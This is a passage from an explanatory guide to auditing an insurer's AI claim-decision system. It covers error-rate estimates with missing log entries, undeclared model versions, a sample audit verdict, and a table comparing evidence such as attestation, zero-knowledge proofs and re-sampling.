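Nobody can check what the model returned in the 600 cases missing from the log. The best estimate of errors among the 100,000 decisions is therefore a range, from about 3,777 (3.8%) if all 600 were right to about 4,377 (4.4%) if all were wrong.

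The margin of error comes on top of this. The highest plausible error rate for logged decisions is 4.9%, and counting every missing decision as wrong raises it to about 5.5% for all 100,000:

0.994 × 4.88% + 0.6% ≈ 5.5%

Without the missing decisions, which make up 0.6% of the total, the whole range would have been below 5% and the verdict would have been different.

### If another model version made some of the decisions

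Suppose the provider attested every logged decision, and 5,000 of them carry a different measurement from the rest. The auditor should first find out what changed, since a security update to the server's software also produces a new measurement. If the model changed, any claim that the declared version made every decision is false.

The 3.8% is still a valid estimate for all the logged decisions, because the auditor sampled them without regard to version, but it describes a mixture of two models. Only about 50 of the 1,000 checks would fall among the 5,000 decisions from the other version, and 5 errors in 50 would be consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 21%. Because this range is so wide, and an attested test of the declared version is no evidence about these decisions, the auditor needs a separate sample of them.

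The parties should agree beforehand whether decisions by an undeclared version count towards the 5%.

### The verdict

If a single version made all the decisions, the auditor could write:

> The insurer claims that its system got at most 5% of its decisions wrong in the twelve months to October. We could not determine whether this is true. We estimate an error rate of 3.8% to 4.4%, depending on 600 decisions missing from the model log. Allowing for sampling error, the rate could be between 2.7% and 5.5%. We did not test the error rate for refusals separately. These figures do not show whether the decision in any particular case was right.

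The insurer can still try to support the claim. If it recovers the 600 missing entries and adjusters find about 450 or more of those decisions right, the top of the range falls to 5% or less. Or the auditor could check about 3,000 logged decisions instead of 1,000. If the error rates stayed the same, the top of the range would fall to about 5% even with every missing decision counted as wrong.

The verdict doesn't settle the homeowner's complaint, and neither does the 2% error rate for high-confidence decisions like hers. That rate is an average, and most of those decisions may be simple approvals.

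### Comparing the kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Is the output genuine? | Did the declared model produce it? | Is it right? | Cost | Whom the auditor trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | No | No | A forecast, useful once tested | Almost nothing, or about ten extra runs | Whoever tested the score |
| Signed log with an outside checkpoint | Yes, if the entry was true when written | Only on the operator's word | No | Very little | The operator and whoever holds the checkpoint |
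| Independent record | Yes, and it can reveal missing decisions | Rarely | Only for facts it contains | Some storage and loss of privacy | The second writer |
| Hardware attestation | Yes, if it covers the output | Yes, if it covers the weights | No | Usually a few percent of speed | The chip maker, whoever holds the machine, and reviewers of the software |
| Re-run under the same seed | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | No | One pass over the text | Whoever recorded the input and seed |
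| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | Yes, if it covers the output | Yes | No | Minutes to over an hour on small models | The cryptography and the checking software |
| Attested accuracy test | No | Only if the decision carries a matching hash | On average, for similar cases | Labelled cases and up to about 11% of the running time | As for attestation, plus whoever wrote the test |
| Proved accuracy test | No | Only with a further proof for the decision | On average, for similar cases | Labelled cases and about two minutes per 512 tokens at 13 billion weights | The cryptography and whoever wrote the test |
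| Random sample that adjusters decide again | No | No | On average, within a margin | Adjusters' time for hundreds of cases | The adjusters and whoever drew the sample |
| Re-performance of one case | No | No | Yes, for that case | Two or three adjusters' time | The adjusters and whoever supplied the file |
| Formal proof | No | No | Yes, for the requirement as written | A lot of work to write, much less to check | The proof checker and whoever wrote the requirement |

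### What to demand

For low-stakes bulk decisions, such as sorting an insurer's mail or approving $50 claims, the auditor should ask for another department's count of decisions, compared regularly with the model log, and a random sample from every confidence band. The insurer should draw a new sample whenever the model or prompt changes. Proving each decision would cost more than most mistakes would. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, and sampling for high-volume use. Attestation is worth having if the provider already offers it.

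When a single decision has high stakes, such as a refusal to pay for an operation, an average error rate isn't enough. A qualified person should decide the case from the patient's own documents, without seeing the model's answer, before the refusal takes effect. The operator should also save the exact input, settings and output, and obtain an attestation when the model runs. South and colleagues suggest that providers answer immediately and prove the computation later, for instance when a customer challenges the result. But Bicakci considers that such proofs require too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights, so for now it is more realistic to require attestation.

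**An uncooperative operator.** Most of the tools in the table need the operator's help. Ansari found that commercial technology supports 15 of 20 ways of governing AI systems in use, but warns that this readiness assumes a cooperative operator. An auditor without one should start with records the operator can't change, such as customers' copies of their letters, bank records and complaints to the regulator. The regulator may be able to order the model provider to hand over its usage log. With legal authority, the regulator could also submit invented claims through the ordinary customer website, so that the insurer can't treat them differently from real ones.

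These records will rarely be complete enough to measure an error rate, so the auditor should choose claims that a single case can disprove. The homeowner's letter and her policy are all the auditor needs to contradict "every refusal cites an exclusion that applies to the loss". Contradicting "at most 5% of our decisions are wrong" would require finding more than 5,000 errors among 100,000 decisions.
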